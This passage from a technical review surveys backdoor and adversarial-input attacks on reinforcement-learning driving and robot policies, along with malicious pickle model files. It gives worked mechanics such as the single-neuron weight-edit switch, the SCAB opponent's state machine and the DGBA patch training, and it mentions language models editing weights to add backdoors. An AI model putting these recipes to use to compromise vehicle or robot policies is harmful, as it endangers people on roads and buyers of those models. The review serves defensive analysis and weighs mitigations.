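However, only the tampered library survives retraining, so a supplier who installs a clean copy and trains from scratch should get a clean policy. The buyer has received the weights but not the buffer. If the buyer fine-tunes the policy with a clean library, the outcome depends on how well ordinary fine-tuning removes this kind of backdoor, which the retraining argument doesn't cover.

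*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed in image classifiers that a backdoor built into a network's structure can survive retraining from scratch, because new weights don't change the structure. The structure is distributed with the model, unlike a rollout buffer. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a scan of Hugging Face flagged the popular file for SoccerTwos, a game-playing policy, because parts of it resemble an architectural backdoor, though the flag doesn't confirm that one exists.

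Some evidence supports the assumption that nobody will spot the tampering. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 people reviewed clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. Before any warning, 8 preferred the backdoored version of one model and 10 preferred the backdoored version of the other. After the researchers told them that a backdoor might be present, only one reviewer found one, and several marked harmless code as suspicious. A rollout buffer has a much simpler job than a vision-language model, so anyone who reviews its code may more easily notice a line that rewrites rewards.

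Attackers have already slipped malicious code into widely used software. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package that some users of the PyTorch machine learning library installed in place of the real component. They give no case of an attacker using such access to put a backdoor in a control policy.

### The same idea in a simulator

Developers also often use simulators made by others. Many simulators take an action and return the next state, while the developer's own code computes the reward. An attacker who writes the simulator may therefore be unable to see or change rewards, which rules out TrojDRL and its successors.

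The Daze attack, by Rathbun and colleagues, has another way of penalizing a policy that doesn't take the target action. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to what the policy sees. If the policy responds with the target action, the simulator shows the same scene again without the trigger and lets it choose normally, so the policy loses no reward by complying. If the policy does anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for several steps and executes random actions instead. Several random steering commands in a row would put the lane-keeping vehicle in the ditch, and the developer's own reward function would then penalize the policy.

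Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in the tampered simulator always takes the target action when it sees the trigger and is also optimal at the original task. The proof assumes that acting randomly is a bad strategy, which is true of almost any driving task. On three simulated robots, Daze reached success rates above 92% with triggers in 1% of steps. TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which the researchers had to adapt for continuous actions, did much worse.

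Rathbun and colleagues also ran Daze policies on physical robots. A wheeled TurtleBot was supposed to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, but with the trigger in view it accelerated and crashed. A Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply and dropped it. They say no one had triggered a reinforcement learning backdoor on a physical robot before. The hardware evidence is mainly video and speed recordings of individual runs, while the success rates for the two tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from the simulator.

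### Turning one neuron into a switch

InfrectroRL adds a backdoor to a policy after training has finished. The attacker downloads someone else's policy, edits a small number of weights and uploads the result under a similar name. The edit takes minutes on a GPU and requires no training data. Vyas and colleagues adapted the method from *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack on image classifiers.

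The attacker picks one neuron in the network's first layer. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum on. With the common ReLU rule, it outputs the sum if this is positive and 0 otherwise:

q(s) = ReLU( Σ wₙsₙ + b )

Here sₙ is the value of pixel n, wₙ is its weight and b is the bias. The attacker makes three changes:

- Every weight outside the trigger area becomes 0, so the rest of the image no longer affects this neuron.
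- Each trigger pixel Δₙ gets the value that pushes the sum highest: white (1) where the weight is positive and black (0) where it is negative.
- The bias is set so that the exact trigger produces a small positive output, λ.

Since every trigger pixel already has its best possible value, any deviation lowers the output. The neuron is therefore active only if

Σ |wₙ(sₙ − Δₙ)| < λ

where the sum runs over the trigger pixels.

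Suppose the trigger covers four pixels with weights 2, −1, 1.5 and −0.5. The best pattern is white, black, white, black (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives a weighted sum of 3.5. If the attacker wants λ = 0.1, the bias must be −3.4.

| Values of the four pixels | Weighted difference from the trigger | Output of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 (exact trigger) | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
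| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (grey road) | 2.5 | 0 |

An output of 0.1 is too weak to steer a vehicle, so the attacker also takes over one neuron in each later layer. Each of these takes input only from the previous switch neuron and multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 10. In a network with three hidden layers, the signal grows from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10. The final weights are +10 for "hard left" and −10 for every other action, so the signal adds 100 to the score for "hard left" and subtracts 100 from the rest. If the ordinary scores differ by only a few points, the policy will almost always turn left. Without the trigger, the switch outputs 0, so the switch neurons add nothing to the scores.

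In this example, the trigger also has to be nearly exact. The switch stays off if all four pixels are wrong by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps between black and white. A sticker filmed through a dirty lens in changing light would rarely come that close. With λ = 1, the pixels could be wrong by almost 0.2, but more ordinary scenes would activate the switch by accident. Vyas and colleagues found that the value of λ made no difference to the damage in their games, but they inserted the trigger digitally, so every pixel was exactly right.

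### What the edit costs when no trigger is present

The neurons on the switch path can no longer do their original work. As long as no ordinary image activates the switch, the edited policy behaves exactly like the original with those neurons removed. Vyas and colleagues call this the pruned policy, and their theorem limits how far its return can differ from that of the original:

|J(π) − J(πₚ)| ≤ 2r_max [ γδ/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ)) ]

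J(π) is the expected return of the original policy and J(πₚ) that of the pruned one. The largest possible reward is r_max, γ is the discount factor, and σ is the amount of random variation the policy adds to its actions. B measures the size of the removed connections, and δ measures how much pruning changes the probabilities of the next state at each step.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. If δ is 0 and B/σ is 0.02, the theorem limits the difference to at most 4 points, which a buyer could easily miss. But a δ of 0.001 adds 19.8 points to the limit. A δ of 0.005 adds 99, which makes the limit almost useless because two policies can't differ by more than 100 anyway. The guarantee is useful only if the pruned vehicle ends up in nearly the same places as the original.

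The theorem also assumes a fully connected network with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and actions drawn from a bell curve around the network's output. Vyas and colleagues write that more layers would be easy to add, but they leave convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, to future research. Their Atari policies process images and choose from a short list of actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The proof also removes one input from the whole network, while the attack takes over a neuron in each layer. The published limit therefore doesn't quite describe the attack, though a similar limit probably holds for removed neurons.

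The measured results are better evidence. InfrectroRL's clean performance was 100% in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, 94% in Beam Rider, 87% in Seaquest and 85% in Qbert. Its success rate was at least 99% in all six games, far more consistent than TrojanentRL's. In Beam Rider, however, TrojDRL had the same success rate and cut the return by more, so InfrectroRL was not always the most harmful attack.

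### Other networks and easier tools

The single-neuron path doesn't work in every network. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DF-LoGiT*, tried it on a vision transformer, an image classifier that repeatedly mixes information from all parts of the picture. The attack never succeeded, and it cut the classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 2%. The mixing seems to dilute the trigger's signal before it reaches the output.

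Shen and colleagues made a different edit that did work. They reserved one number inside the transformer for the trigger signal and stopped the later layers from overwriting it. The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on three classifiers and reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. The edit took under 4 milliseconds. They also made a version that needs two of three patches in the picture, so one chance pattern is less likely to set it off. An attacker who wants to edit a transformer-based driving model would probably have to start from an edit like this rather than from InfrectroRL.

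Adding a backdoor by editing weights also requires less skill than it used to. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose language models a classifier's weights and a description of the backdoor to add. The language models had no training examples and could not run the classifier. All five succeeded on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and one successful edit changed only six weights. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a larger image classifier and a small language model that sorts news articles. The study did not test control policies, but many of them are small networks and are probably not much harder to edit than a news classifier.

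### An opponent that loses on purpose

SCAB targets buyers who train their own policy but download an opponent or partner for it to train with. The supplied agent cannot tamper with the buyer's observations, rewards or weights, and can only make legal moves. It trains the backdoor into the buyer's policy by losing at selected times.

Before delivery, the attacker trains three networks. One plays well. Another loses as fast as possible: in Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist. A third network works out from the screen what the buyer's policy has just done, with an accuracy above 99.5%. A short program combines them and switches between four states:

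1. Winning: the agent plays normally. With a small probability, 3% in the main experiments, it moves on to triggering.
2. Triggering: it performs the trigger sequence, usually four steps of doing nothing.
3. Observing: it plays normally again and checks the next four actions of the buyer's policy. At the first one that differs from the response the attacker wants, it returns to winning.
4. Rewarding: if all four actions match, it loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward, and then returns to winning.

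The buyer's policy learns the response because it increases the policy's expected return. Suppose that the policy loses 0.3 points on average by standing still for four steps, and that the opponent then gives away a point about 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, that point is worth 0.82, so standing still earns a net 0.52. The rewards are genuine, and someone reading a log of them would see only an opponent that sometimes plays badly. After training, any opponent that knows the sequence can use it and then play to win.

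For the delivery vehicle, the supplied agent might be a simulated car that brakes twice, then pulls over if the vehicle drifts left in response. With the road clear, the vehicle arrives sooner and earns more reward. The attack works only if the car's behaviour has a real effect on the vehicle's return.

### How much SCAB depends on the setting

*Fox in the Henhouse* reports a peak success rate above 90% and a peak fall in return of more than 80%, with 3% of the data corrupted. It tests three two-player Atari games with two learning algorithms and two kinds of network: a CNN, which sees only the last ten frames, and an LSTM, whose memory reaches further back. The table gives the results for PPO, and its last two columns show how much the return fell when the opponent spent 10% or 30% of its steps on the trigger.

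| Game | Network | Trigger success | Drop at 10% | Drop at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CNN | 34% | 18% | 39% |
| Pong | LSTM | 48% | 47% | 74% |
| Boxing | CNN | 35% | 21% | 35% |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91% | 18% | 84% |
| Surround | CNN | 67% | 12% | 44% |
| Surround | LSTM | 83% | 50% | 92% |

Only one of the twelve combinations, Boxing with PPO and an LSTM, exceeded 90%. The return fell by more than 80% in three of them. All three used an LSTM and an opponent that spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. Memory probably helps because the reward arrives some time after the response. The type of game also matters, because a player can nearly ignore the opponent and still do well in Pong but not in Boxing.

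The 3% is the probability of starting a trigger, not the share of affected steps. In the published algorithm, the agent makes this random choice at every winning step. A trigger would then start after about 33 steps on average and last for four, and the deliberate losses add more affected steps. The affected share of play is therefore probably well above 3%. This matters for the comparison with older attacks, which the researchers limited to 3% of the data.

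The attack can be more noticeable than the training curves suggest. In Pong with a CNN, an untampered policy averaged 18.9 points against a normal opponent, while the backdoored one averaged 15.3. Lowering the probability to 1% raised the backdoored policy's average to 18.8 points, and the success rate stayed at about 33%, so a patient attacker would presumably choose the lower setting.

In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, the attack succeeded between 38% and 42% of the time. In another test, the attacker was a teammate of the buyer's policy and sabotaged the team whenever the policy failed to give the desired response. This worked 42% of the time, and the return fell from 10.0 to 3.3 at the highest rate of triggers. In Simple Push, a game with continuous movements, success reached 78%, but the policy's clean score worsened from −24.4 to −42.7, a drop large enough that most buyers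 would reject it.

Success in Pong ranged from 14.5% to 67.3% depending on the three-step sequence, and repeated moves generally worked better than mixed ones. The researchers also trained a network to pick the best moments to insert the trigger during training. Success then generally exceeded 80% in training but fell to between 12% and 26% in testing. The network had picked moments when responding to the trigger did not reduce the policy's performance, so the policy never learned to respond when doing so would reduce it.

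### Access, persistence and distance from real driving

| | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL | SCAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must get accepted | A tampered training library | An edited copy of the weights | An opponent or partner, with its own code |
| What activates the backdoor later | A patch in the image | Nearly exact values of certain pixels | Another agent's movements |
| What should remove it | Training from scratch with a clean library | Returning to the original weights | Training from scratch without the supplied agent |
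| Where researchers tested it | Six Atari games | The same six games | Three two-player Atari games, a four-player game and a pushing task |

Vyas and colleagues stress that their attackers need less access than earlier ones. This is convincing for InfrectroRL, since anyone can download a public policy, edit it and upload the copy. The attacker still has to get a buyer to choose the copy, and a digital signature on the original could expose the change. TrojanentRL gives the attacker more access than the claim suggests, because malicious code in a training library runs on the supplier's own computer, where it may be able to steal files or replace the finished weights. Corrupting the rewards is useful to the attacker mainly because it is hard to notice and the backdoor reaches the buyer inside an apparently normal policy.

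SCAB's attacker never touches the buyer's training data, but *Fox in the Henhouse* acknowledges that the supplied agent needs a program, in addition to its weights, to track rewards and switch between behaviours. A buyer who accepts only a plain network and runs it with their own code would block the current attack. The researchers suggest that future work might hide the reward tracking and switching inside the network.

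Fine-tuning is not a reliable way to remove at least two of the attacks. After 128,000 further steps against normal opponents, SCAB's success rate in Surround fell from 83.2% to 69.5%, and triggers could still cut the return by two thirds. For edited image classifiers, Cao and colleagues prove that fine-tuning leaves the switch path unchanged if none of the new images activates it, because a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 passes no gradient back to its weights. The same should be true of a control policy with this kind of switch, although weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every training step, could slowly weaken the switch.

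All three attacks were tested in conditions far from real driving. The Atari policies see small, clean images, in which the researchers could place a trigger exactly. InfrectroRL would probably be the hardest to transfer to a road, because its backdoor activates on pixel values that a real camera rarely reproduces. SCAB's trigger would be easier to stage there, since one driver can brake twice in front of another, but a driver can't give the other rewards as freely as a Pong player can by letting the ball go past. Daze has come closest to real driving by making two laboratory robots crash, but the robots had learned their tasks in near-copies of the rooms where they crashed.

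## Attacks through the sensors of real vehicles and robots

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the trigger directly into the policy's input. A person beside a road can put an object in view of a vehicle's sensors or drive a car past the vehicle, but can't control anything else it measures. Some attacks have worked under these limits on small indoor robots and in driving simulators. None of the studies below tested an attack on a public road.

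The two robots that crashed under the Daze attack used depth cameras, which measure distance instead of colour. A flat sticker would hardly register on them, so Rathbun and colleagues cut a plus sign out of foam and hung it from the ceiling in front of the robot. During training they had slightly varied the position, size and depth values of the simulated plus sign, so the policy didn't need an exact match. The robots' only input was depth images, whereas many vehicles combine several kinds of sensor.

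### A patch changes only part of the input

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, studied a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot whose policy receives a camera image and 36 distances from a lidar (a laser rangefinder). The backdoor's trigger, a printed patch on the floor, changes the image but not the lidar readings, which vary with the robot's position. A policy that learned the trigger alongside one set of readings may therefore not respond to it alongside another. Odometry, which estimates a robot's movement from its wheels, would cause the same difficulty, but this policy didn't use it.

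Their attack, DGBA (diffusion-guided backdoor attack), trains the policy on many different patches instead of one. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a patch of 16 by 16 pixels remains. Starting from a policy that already drives well, each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy drives 2,048 steps, and the attacker selects the 5% with the largest advantage, positive or negative. These are the steps that affect learning most.
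2. The diffusion model produces a patch for each selected step. Software varies its brightness, contrast and scale, sometimes covers part of it, and pastes it into the lower middle of the camera image.
3. The attacker adjusts the policy's weights so that its response to the patched image moves closer to a target action a⁺, such as a sharp right turn.
4. The attacker freezes the policy and adjusts the diffusion model so that its patches produce the target action more reliably.

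Steps 3 and 4 both reduce

L = E[ ℓ( π(x̃ₚ, s), a⁺ ) ]

where x̃ₚ is the camera image with patch p in it, and ℓ measures how far the robot's speed and turning rate are from the target. The average E runs over camera images, lidar readings and patches.

Huang and colleagues print only one patch from the diffusion model for the physical test. Training with varied patches still matters, because a policy that responds to many patches should also respond to one that is printed slightly wrong.

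They trained the policies in a simulator and tested them on the robot in an indoor space with fixed obstacles. The table first gives the share of runs without a patch in which the robot reached its goal. It then gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of runs in which the robot carried out the target behaviour after seeing the patch. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

| Attack | PPO: goal reached / attack success | TRPO: goal reached / attack success |
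|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% / – | 93.4% / – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% / 34.5% | 82.5% / 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% / 57.0% | 88.2% / 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% / 21.3% | 87.9% / 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% / 83.5% | 90.7% / 76.3% |

SleeperNets had reached 100% in six simulated tasks, and some of its drop on real hardware may be unrelated to sensors. It was built for tasks with a short list of actions, while the TurtleBot3 policy outputs continuous speeds. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted SleeperNets to continuous actions, it reached at most 7.5% on three simulated robots without cameras.

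DGBA with a single fixed patch is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded in 43.4% of runs. The success rate was 56.7% without the variations in brightness and scale, and 51.6% when the attacker chose the training steps to poison at random. Poisoning 15% of steps instead of 5% raised the success rate to 89.4%, but in runs without the patch, the robot then reached its goal only 81.6% of the time.

Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of many patches to the changing lidar readings. They support this with an inequality that they present as intuition and do not derive, and they report no test without the lidar. The policy may instead have become more tolerant of changes in the camera image.

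The paper also describes the attacker as able to insert patches into only a small part of the training data. However, its published algorithm also adjusts the policy's weights directly and uses the policy to train the diffusion model. A dishonest supplier could do all of this, but someone who had only tampered with a dataset could not.

### Other vehicles as the trigger

An overtaking car appears in the camera image and the lidar readings at the same time, so an attacker who uses cars as the trigger largely avoids the partial-control problem. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies to turn left or brake suddenly when two other cars performed a particular manoeuvre (*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*).

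The attacker first needs many recordings of the manoeuvre. Writing out each car's position at every moment would be slow, so Chen, Feng and colleagues describe the manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. For two cars that pass the victim together, the description is

Φ = F[t₁, t₂](car 1 is in region R₁) ∧ F[t₁, t₂](car 2 is in region R₂)

F means "at some moment between t₁ and t₂", and ∧ means "and". Another operator, G, means "at every moment" and can require a car to stay in a region or keep out of it.

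Simple rule-based drivers then steer the two cars, and a program scores the result. A positive score means the cars met the description. Under the usual scoring rules, F takes each car's highest score over the run, and ∧ takes the lower of the two cars' scores. If car 1 gets 0.4 metres inside its region but car 2 never comes closer than 3 metres to its own, the score is −3. The program then changes the starting positions and speeds and repeats the process.

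The attacker adds the successful recordings to the training data, replaces the victim's actions with the target action and assigns them a high reward. In the experiments, these recordings made up 10% of the data. The policies learn by offline reinforcement learning, from a fixed set of recordings instead of new driving. Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine the attacker as an outside company that annotates driving data. That seems unrealistic, because annotators usually label objects in existing recordings. This attacker also has to add staged drives and change actions and rewards, which a supplier could do easily.

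Policies trained this way also reacted to manoeuvres that only resembled the trigger. With the two-car trigger, for example, a single passing car could set off the sudden turn. Negative training reduces this problem by adding an equal number of recordings in which the cars do something similar but the victim drives normally. It cut the victim's failure rate during similar manoeuvres from 100% on all three test maps to between 0% and 11%.

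The attack is less reliable if the near misses are too similar to the real trigger. On the easiest map, the trigger caused failure in 100% of drives when Chen, Feng and colleagues used recordings with scores below −15, but in 91% when they allowed scores up to −10.

The experiments used five learning methods in the driving simulator MetaDrive. This table shows how often the car failed to reach its destination over 100 drives when its policy had been trained with Coptidice, an offline method, to turn left suddenly.

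| Situation | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered policy, no trigger | 0% | 23% | 18% |
| Two cars pass at the same time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One car passes while another overtakes | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One car brakes while another overtakes | 90% | 73% | 56% |

Without the trigger, the tampered policies failed in 0% to 34% of drives. On the easy map, the victim's average distance from an untampered policy's path rose from 1.5 to 107, presumably in metres, when the two cars passed it.

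The attack was less effective against the other methods. BCQ, another offline method, failed in 69% to 83% of triggered drives, and CDT, which is designed for safety, failed in 65% to 73%. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recordings, failed on the hard map in 35% of drives without the trigger and 31% with it. The trigger still increased the car's average distance from an untampered policy's path there, from 1.7 to 20.1.

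MetaDrive gave these policies 259 numbers, including their own speed and the distances to nearby objects, rather than camera images, so they didn't have to do most of the work of perception. Randomly deleting 5% of the lidar points to simulate fog still left a failure rate of 89% on the medium map. Chen, Feng and colleagues leave physical tests to future work.

### Attacks that need no backdoor

Even a policy from an honest supplier can fail if an attacker makes small changes to its input. If the policy's weights are public, as with NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, and the buyer deploys it unchanged, every attacker has white-box access and can use the weights to calculate which changes do the most harm.

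A simplified example shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose a policy turns 26 input numbers into an acceleration command between −1 and 1, and each input has a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker who knows the weights and may change each input by 0.03 can choose the changes so that they all shift the command in the same direction, by a total of 26 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.39. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.08. If a command of 1 means an acceleration of 7.6 m/s², the calculated attack adds about 3 m/s², enough to send a waiting car into a junction.

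Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in SUMO, a traffic simulator, in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*. The policy controls a car's acceleration during a left turn across oncoming traffic. Its 26 inputs describe the car's speed and heading, and the position and movement of the six nearest vehicles.

The attacker in this study sees the true inputs and knows the policy's weights, but may interfere in only 5 of at most 30 steps. It is itself a trained network, rewarded only for safety failures such as collisions. At each step it decides whether to attack and which acceleration u it wants the car to choose. It then searches for a change δ that minimises

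‖u − π(s + δ)‖²

while keeping every number within ε of its true value. The search takes 50 small steps, each in the direction that the policy's gradients indicate.

Their defence, CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains the driving policy and this attacker alternately. Attacked steps are rare, so CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also limits how much the policy's action probabilities may differ between the true and altered input. The table gives the share of successful turns.

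| Size of change (ε) | Plain PPO | SAC with a safety limit | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 96.33% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 17.83% | 68.00% | 96.33% |
| 0.05 | 12.67% | 48.17% | 95.60% |
| 0.07 | 10.00% | 38.67% | 61.33% |

SAC is another reinforcement learning algorithm, and the version with a safety limit was the strongest of the six alternatives under attack.

If the inputs are scaled so that the policy's 200-metre sensing range equals 1, a change of 0.03 shifts another car's observed position by 6 metres.

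CARRL also drives more slowly than PPO, averaging 10.98 m/s without an attack compared with 12.97 m/s, which may explain some of its robustness. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, found that simulated cars that drove more slowly committed no safety violations under attacks of up to 0.10. Wei and colleagues don't compare CARRL with a plain policy that drives equally slowly.

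### Would the robust policy withstand a new attacker?

CARRL was the only policy in the table trained against the type of attacker used to test it. That gives it an advantage it wouldn't have against someone who designed an attack after reading the paper.

Such an attacker would start with the finished policy. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, explain that finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the false observation it presents, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Anyone with the weights can train this attack in private for as long as they like.

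Wei and colleagues also tested a second attacker, which could interfere at every step. Against it, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than that of a version trained on constant attacks, and its success rate was 6.5% lower. If these are percentage points, an extra third of the drives ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn, presumably because the car was still waiting when time ran out. But this attacker calculates its changes the same way as the first. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) describes a different attack on driving policies that also interferes only at selected moments, and reports higher collision rates than earlier methods. Wei and colleagues discuss that attack but don't test CARRL against it.

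*RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, warns that policies trained on attacked inputs may cope poorly with attacks they haven't seen. In a simulated driving task, Fan and colleagues attacked policies trained this way. The policies had at most 15 safety violations per drive under random noise, but 65 to 72 under a calculated attack of the same size, compared with 97 for an ordinary policy.

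A limit on how much the action may change seems more promising. Fan and colleagues tested three versions, which reduced violations in that task to between 1 and 56. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason. They prove that

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [ 2r_max / (1 − γ)² ] × D

Here π_wc is the same policy acting on the most harmful inputs the attacker may present. D, which lies between 0 and 1, is the average difference between the two sets of action probabilities. A small D therefore means a small loss of return. CARRL includes a limit of this kind, which may account for much of its success.

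However, this guarantee is weak in practice, like the theorem about InfrectroRL's pruned policies. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can't differ by more than 100, but the factor in front of D is 20,000, so the guarantee is useful only when D is below 0.005.

The 96.33% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of CARRL's performance against a determined attacker. Its protection can weaken quickly, as the 61.33% for changes of 0.07 shows.

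A robust policy can also lose its protection when a supplier transfers it to a buyer. Venkatesh and colleagues studied policies that score every action and normally pick the one with the highest score. In two small grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, training on attacked data made these policies little more robust than ordinary training did. Most of the protection came from a cautious rule used during operation. The rule considers every true state that could have produced the observation and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. A buyer who copied only the weights and used the normal rule would lose most of the protection.

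### How much do secret weights help?

Fan and colleagues tested attackers with and without access to the policy's weights on a small robot car that drove around an indoor track. The attacker without the weights used recordings of safe driving to build three models: a substitute policy, a model of how the car moves, and a model that scores how different a situation looks from safe driving. It calculated its changes on these models and used them against the real policy.

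The car left the track in 17 of 19 drives under this attack, and in all 5 drives when the attacker used the real weights. It never left the track in 5 drives with random changes of the same size. A broader measure of the attack's effect, which counts speeding and the part of the drive missed after leaving the track, averaged 65% without the weights and 82% with them. With so few drives, that difference could be due to chance.

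Keeping the weights secret mattered more against a simpler attack, which only tries to change the car's action as much as possible. The damage from this attack fell from 84% with the weights to 35% without them. Secrecy therefore weakens some attacks, but a buyer shouldn't rely on it if attackers can get recordings of the vehicle's driving.

Both this attack and the one on CARRL changed numbers inside the control system. Fan and colleagues assumed the attacker had already broken into the software that processes the camera image, and they did not try to fool the camera. A person at the roadside can't shift 26 numbers independently, so the success rates above probably overstate what that person could do.

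Physical versions exist in research. Wei and colleagues describe 2022 work by Buddareddygari and others, who calculated a fixed visual patch that steers a driving policy without a backdoor. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites attacks that use the movements of surrounding vehicles.

### From a robot's floor to a road

Speed is one reason to doubt that the robot results would apply to cars. The TurtleBot3 moves at no more than 0.22 metres per second and takes at least 22 images per second, or at least one per centimetre travelled. A car driving at 50 km/h and taking ten images per second, the rate in the lane-keeping example, travels 1.4 metres between images, so a patch on the road would appear large and sharp in only a few of them.

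Chen, Feng and colleagues add that visual triggers are sensitive to viewpoint, distance and lighting. Their own trigger should be less sensitive, because a car remains recognisable from many angles. It requires two drivers with good timing, but they don't need to drive at precise speeds. When the passing cars drove at a speed of 60, the trigger worked at victim speeds from 25 to 80 mph. Attempts to make the policy respond to only one passing speed failed.

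### Identical copies across a fleet

A fleet operator usually installs the same policy in many vehicles. Even if the policy's weights aren't public, an attacker can therefore buy or rent one vehicle, practise on it in private until an attack works, and then use the attack on the others.

A fleet also makes unreliable attacks worthwhile. Suppose a patch on the road works on one in ten passes. A vehicle that drives over it once will probably be unaffected, but if 300 vehicles from the fleet pass in a day, about 30 will malfunction at the same place. Such a cluster would be hard to predict from the safety records of individual vehicles.

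A large fleet can also make a backdoor easier to detect. Chen, Feng and colleagues searched recordings of real American traffic from 2005 and 2006 for the three manoeuvres that trigger their backdoor. Two cars passing another at the same time made up 0.13% of all passing events, and the other two manoeuvres made up 0.10% and 0.065% by a rougher estimate. If Bolt's planned 25,000 robotaxis all ran the same tampered policy, and other cars passed each of them 100 times a day, the first manoeuvre would occur by chance about 3,250 times a day across the fleet. Even if only a few of these set off the backdoor, an operator that compared incidents across vehicles might notice the pattern. It could then replace the policy in every vehicle with one update.

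Using policies from two suppliers would limit the damage from a backdoor, unless both policies had learned from the same poisoned data. Using two suppliers may help less against small input changes. In simulation, Fan and colleagues built their attack from recordings of one policy and used it on a separately trained policy for the same task. Across 11 pairs of policies, the typical attack did about as much harm as one built from the target's own recordings.

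## Unsafe model files, digital signatures and suppliers' legal duties

Suppliers deliver policies as files, and in some formats the sender can hide a program that runs when the buyer opens the file. This attack needs no trigger and no knowledge of reinforcement learning. It can do more damage than a backdoor in the weights, because it can give the attacker control of the buyer's computer and access to the passwords, source code and other policies on it.

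### Formats that run code when opened

Python, the usual language for machine learning, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when it opens the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of risky instruction: those that import a function by name, those that call it, and those that change something already present in the running program. Legitimate files need such instructions to rebuild the parts of a network, but an attacker can use them to import the function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with any command they choose. The command runs while the policy loads, before the buyer has tested anything.

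A safetensors file holds only arrays of numbers and a header that describes them, so opening it does not run code. Its developers created the format because PyTorch uses pickle, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The format does not protect against tampered weights, and a safetensors file could hold those edited by InfrectroRL.

Pickle files remain common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The share could be quite different for control policies, many of which probably have fewer downloads than that.

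### How Stable Baselines3 saves a policy

Stable Baselines3 (SB3) is a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms. It saves a trained policy as a zip archive, which according to Stable Baselines3's *On saving and loading* contains:

- a settings file in JSON, a plain text format, with details such as the learning rate and the permitted actions;
- the policy's weights and the state of the training algorithm, in PyTorch files;
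- the SB3 version and a description of the computer that saved the policy.

JSON can't store some settings, such as a custom function that lowers the learning rate during training. SB3 converts these with cloudpickle, a library similar to pickle that can also store functions, and places the result in the settings file as text. A buyer who opens the JSON file in an editor sees readable settings next to long strings of letters and digits that may contain a program. The developers list the reliance on cloudpickle as a drawback, but the reason they give is that files may fail to load under another version of Python.

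To download a policy from Hugging Face with Stable Baselines3's companion tool, the buyer must set an option called TRUST_REMOTE_CODE to "True", which permits pickle loading. Stable Baselines3's *Integrations* clearly advises users to make sure they can trust the organisation that uploaded the file, but buyers who follow the printed example turn off the protection against pickle loading.

Much of the risky material is useful only for further training. The buyer needs the weights, the network definition and the input scaling to drive the lane-keeping vehicle, but not the learning-rate function. SB3 lets users skip stored objects when loading, though this option is meant for broken objects. The buyer could also open the archive on an isolated computer, copy the weights into a safetensors file and use only that file from then on.

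### Malicious uploads

Attackers already use public repositories this way. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. About a year later, the security firm ReversingLabs found two more that had evaded detection, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on the site that ran system commands when loaded.

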